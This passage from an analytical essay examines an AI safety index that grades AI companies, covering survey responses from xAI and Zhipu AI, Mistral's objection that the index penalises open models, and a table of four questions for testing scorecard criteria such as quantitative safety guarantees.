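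xAI and Zhipu AI answered the 85 questions, or some of them. Asked for its existential safety plan, on which the survey said the panel would grade it, xAI gave the address of its post announcing the Grok chatbot. Asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, it wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk. Zhipu AI did supply a number when asked about quantitative risk thresholds, a "leakage rate of 0.02%", but it was for content security, which has nothing to do with losing control of a model.

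No company in the appendix objects that the standard is impossible to meet or the panel biased, but this is weak evidence that they endorse either. The companies wrote before seeing their grades, and the Institute kept only the parts of their emails about safety practices, so it may have cut any complaints.

By 2026 five of nine companies were answering the survey, and Tegmark told Axios that the exercise was "already having an impact in internal discussions". "It shows that they care," he said. Companies may also be answering to improve their grades, because answering the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing. But xAI, one of the two companies that filled in the first survey, for the first time failed to submit one in 2026.

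Mistral made the most substantial objection. It told Axios in July 2026 that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls. It also said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is also a danger, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on it.

The first half of this objection is partly right about the quantitative column, because a low bound is harder to defend once the weights are public. But the difficulty comes from the developer having less control over what happens, and a measure of control should reflect that. Mistral could still publish a bound for the models its own staff use. Reviewers considered the second half of the objection in 2024, noting that Meta's open approach might reduce some risks from concentrated power, but they still gave Meta an F.

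Releasing its weights openly doesn't explain Mistral's F. A company that does so can also publish a strategy, safety research and a monitoring plan, but the staff found none of these from Mistral.

### Four questions for any criterion of this kind

Scorecards for AI companies are multiplying, and others will include demands that no company has met. A reader can test such a demand with four questions. The table applies them to the quantitative column and three other criteria, including SaferAI's criterion for a company's risk tolerance.

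| Criterion | Could anyone pass? | Does partial progress count? | Is the weight known? | Would grades differ without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index: quantitative safety plan column | Yes with an honest, high bound; not with a very low one | No | No | Unknown |
| Index, 2024: guarantees for an A | Probably not | Yes, through the lower grades | Not applicable | No, since nobody came close |
| Index: human uplift trials | Yes, three companies had run them by 2024 | At each reviewer's discretion | No | Unknown |
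| SaferAI: risk tolerance with a probability | Yes, it takes a decision | Yes | Yes, 2.3% of the total | Yes, by an amount anyone can calculate |

One way to test whether a criterion is fair is to look for a company, in any year or industry, that has met it. If none has, the next question is whether companies lack the knowledge or the willingness. Question 84 of the 2024 survey is a useful model because it separates the two, since a company that refuses to name the risk it would accept can't claim that the science isn't ready.

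A company that has defined the harm, measured its monitor's miss rate and admitted that it can't go further has done more than one that has done nothing, but a column with only "found" and "not found" gives both the same entry. Stepped scores avoid this, as would a short note in the cell about what is missing.

Unless readers know how much weight reviewers gave to the demand for quantitative guarantees, they can't tell whether it decided the grade or had little effect. Expert discretion has real advantages, since a fixed formula would force every reviewer to weigh a publication count and a missing strategy in the same proportion. But reviewers could keep that discretion even if the index published their average weights afterwards.

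Comparing editions gives a rough check on whether the grade would differ without the criterion. The best grade for existential safety was a D+ in 2024, when the sheet had no quantitative column, and again in July 2026, when it had one. The panel and the scale had also changed, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is some evidence against the claim that missing quantitative guarantees caused the low grades.
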